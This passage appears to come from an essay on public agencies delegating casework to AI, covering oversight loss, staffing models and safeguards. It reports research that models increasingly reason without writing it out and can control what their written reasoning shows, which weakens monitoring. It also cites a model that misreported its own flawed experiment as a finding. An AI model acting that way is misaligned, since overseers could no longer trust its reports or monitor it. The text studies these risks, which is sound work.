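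Bun's experience after the rewrite is less encouraging. By July 27, more than ten weeks after the rewrite finished, the project had not released it as a stable version. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that the number of undecided changes proposed by the project's AI account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reported that Bun had missed several announced dates by mid-August. Both writers are critics, software is often late, and a waiting change does not necessarily indicate a fault. But if AI proposes changes faster than people can judge them, people must either let the changes wait or approve them without much thought. The agency responsible for a benefit program would face the same choice.

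Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI he used, and GitHub was promoting its own product. The agents certainly wrote the code, but these interests are a reason to doubt how easily others could repeat the work.

### Using AI to check AI

AI could also take over some case checking. A person can recheck a few thousand decisions a year, while a second model could recheck all of them and pass the doubtful ones to an official. This would catch errors that checking a sample would miss, provided the two models make different mistakes. But models that learned from similar data may misread a rule in the same way, just as Prony's two workshops would both have got the same wrong results from a bad formula.

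Developers already use AI to monitor AI agents. Typically, one leading model reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes out while it works, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. That reasoning is the nearest thing a trained model has to a readable program. An official could read it and see, for example, that a model refused a claim because it had misread a date.

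This kind of monitoring is getting harder. The institute tests leading models before their release, and in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that improvements in initial training make models better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that later training can make them better at controlling what it shows. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

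The institute mainly wants to catch AI agents that do something they should not, such as taking an unauthorized action. This is less of a concern with a model that sorts letters, and an agency can check such a model's decisions against the evidence in the file without seeing its reasoning. The finding matters more for AI agents that can change records or send payments, and for any agency that plans to replace its reviewers with a model's explanations.

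Tests of whole work tasks suggest another limit. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from their own research group and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The best two models averaged 65 percent in October. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with a cap set so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a person had to notice that the setup was at fault.

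*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports another round of tests in November, which included newer versions of both leading models. None of the six models met the standard for employees. Research tasks are more open-ended than most benefit claims, so models may do better on routine claims. Hong and colleagues had already handed some of their simple chart-making to AI and expect other tasks to follow.

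Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from tax work. A woman who had moved out of her condo asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would qualify her for a large tax exclusion, but did not tell her that she would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed past August 2027. Someone checking only the answer to her question would have marked it correct. Surge sells services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more work. One case also cannot show how often models leave out something important.

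AI is therefore a better substitute for system knowledge than for the other parts of oversight. It can make old code much cheaper to read and replace, and an agency that uses it this way may avoid depending on old code for decades, as the IRS has with its master file. The evidence that AI can replace experienced case checkers is weaker, though that may soon change. AI changes supplier supervision least, because an agency that relies on one supplier's model to judge another's still needs someone who can tell whether both are wrong.

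### What happens when an agency delegates to AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) analyzes the problem with principal-agent theory, which political scientists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a tax agency, gives work to an agent, such as a contractor, and cannot fully observe what the agent does. A contractor may cut corners to save money. An AI system has no such motive, but biased training data or a badly defined goal can still make its results differ from what the agency wanted.

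Wuttke and colleagues identify three difficulties. Assessability is whether the agency can understand and evaluate how the system reaches its decisions. Dependency is whether the agency could stop using the system. Contestability is whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision. All three get worse as the system's expertise outgrows the agency's, because the agency becomes less able to monitor or overrule it. They call the result "failure by success." The system works well at first, so the agency uses it more widely and lets its own staff go. By the time the agency discovers the drawbacks, going back is difficult.

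To test how the public might react, they ran an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read descriptions of a tax office, a welfare office and a system for assessing bail risks. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes. Others had AI doing it faster and more cheaply, and some of those added a paragraph about one of the three difficulties. Participants then answered questions, on scales from 1 to 7, about their trust in government and whether people were losing control over its decisions.

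Describing only AI's benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description mentioned dependency, that feeling rose to 5.43, and the share of people above the middle of the scale rose from 45 to 82 percent. The other two difficulties had similar effects. All three lowered trust below its level for offices run by officials, and about two-thirds of the people who read about them wanted the government to use less AI.

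The descriptions make these results hard to interpret. In the one about dependency in the tax office, the agency had laid off many auditors, the AI had made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, and nobody left could find the cause. Participants may have been reacting to the errors as much as to the dependency. A fairer comparison would have included an office that was run by officials and had also failed badly. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike such an outcome once they hear about it, but it doesn't test whether AI causes such outcomes. Wuttke and colleagues base that claim on theory.

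The argument about dependency is broadly sound. Suppose an agency lays off half of its reviewers, spends the savings elsewhere, and finds two years later that the AI system is unreliable. It has to pay for new reviewers while still paying for the system, which it can't switch off until they are ready. The remaining reviewers have to train them while also correcting the system's mistakes. The supplier knows all this when it negotiates the next contract. Denmark's tax agency could go back to collecting debts by hand because it still had collectors, and even then unpaid debts grew.

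Frimpong adds that a system's results can remain in an agency's records after the agency stops using the system. If a faulty model marked a family as a fraud risk, the mark may stay in the family's file, where an official could mistake it for a colleague's finding. The agency might also use the file to train the next model. Rehiring reviewers would not solve this unless they knew which entries to distrust.

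### A model of an office with 100 reviewers

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the timing depends on staffing decisions. An office starts with 100 trained reviewers and needs at least 60 to check its decisions properly. Each year, 8 percent of its reviewers leave. In some versions the office cuts 30 reviewers at the start, about the same proportion as the IRS lost in 2025. In others it trains new reviewers, who start at the end of each year and then leave at the same rate as everyone else.

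| Staffing decision | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | First year-end below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut, no training | 85 | 66 | 43 | Year 7 |
| Cut of 30, no training | 59 | 46 | 30 | Year 2 |
| No cut, 4 trained a year | 92 | 83 | 72 | Year 20 |
| Cut of 30, 4 trained a year | 67 | 63 | 59 | Year 9 |
| No cut, 8 trained a year | 100 | 100 | 100 | Never |

Without training, the early cut brings the shortage forward by five years. But from the sixth year on, the office that cut staff early and kept training has more reviewers than the one that avoided layoffs and trained nobody. A government that promises no layoffs can still run out of experts if it stops hiring, and because nobody loses a job, there may be little protest to draw attention to the shortage.

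The result depends heavily on the departure rate. If only 4 percent left each year, the office with no cut and no training would not fall below 60 until year 13. If 8 percent left and those who stayed also lost 5 percent of their ability each year through disuse, it would have the equivalent of fewer than 60 reviewers by year 4. Skill probably doesn't fade at a steady rate, and the studies of doctors and accountants don't give a rate that an agency could use here.

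The number of reviewers the office needs matters just as much. If AI let 30 reviewers do the work of 60, the office that cut 30 people and trained nobody would have enough reviewers until year 11 instead of year 2. If AI instead doubled the number of decisions without helping each reviewer check more of them, the office would need 120 reviewers and would be short from the first day. Whether an early cut is reckless or harmless therefore depends on how much AI helps reviewers, which an agency can measure before making the cut.

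An office that reacts late also keeps losing staff while it trains replacements. Suppose training takes two years and each office starts it only when its staff falls below 60. The uncut office would start at the end of year 7 and have 47 of its original staff left when its first new reviewers were ready at the end of year 9. The office that made the cut would start at the end of year 2 and have 50 left two years later. Both would also have to take some of those people away from checking to teach.

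### Four safeguards and what they cost

An agency can slow the loss in several ways. The table shows roughly how much staff time each would take in the same invented office, assuming that the office decides 100,000 cases a year, that checking a case takes an hour and that a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

| Safeguard | How it works | Illustrative cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 3,000 random cases by hand each year | Finds errors that nobody has reported and gives staff practice | About 2 reviewers' time a year | Can miss rare errors |
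| Training 4 reviewers a year | Replaces some of the people who leave | 8 trainee salaries a year, plus teaching time | Takes two years to produce anyone |
| Keeping code and records | Lets people find out later why the system did something | Storage, staff time and contract terms | Preserves no skill |
| Delaying a cut of 30 people by two years | Keeps experienced staff while the system is new | About 55 years of salary in total | Protects the office only temporarily |

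Random checks take little work for what they can reveal. If an error affects one case in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. One example may look like an isolated slip, though, so the office would need to look for similar cases. It should also check extra cases from small groups, because if only 2 percent of claimants are self-employed, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 60 of them.

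The hand-checked cases can also help with training. Eight trainees could each decide 375 of them a year before seeing the computer's answer, and an experienced reviewer could then go through each result with the trainee. Training posts have the largest effect on the ten-year figures, but they are easy to cut. A manager who cancels them saves eight salaries immediately and may have left the job before the shortage appears.

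An agency should keep the code of an ordinary program and the reason for each change, but for a trained model it also has to record which version it used, what instructions and documents the model received, and what the official changed afterward. The contract has to give the agency the right to keep all this and, ideally, to rerun old cases on the old version. Frimpong proposes a checklist for agencies that withdraw an AI system. They would preserve a record of its decisions, review what went wrong, repair the harm and name someone who remains responsible. He expects few organizations to do this unless a regulator or a purchasing rule requires it. AI can search forty years of notes in an afternoon, which makes it more valuable to have kept good ones.

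Delaying the cut costs the most. Keeping 30 people for two more years would cost 60 years of salary, or about 55 after normal departures. Those people could compare the system's decisions with their own while its faults were still new, and the agency could learn how many reviewers it really needed. It could also avoid layoffs altogether, because departures of 8 percent a year would shrink the office by 30 people in a little over four years, but it would have no control over which 30 left.
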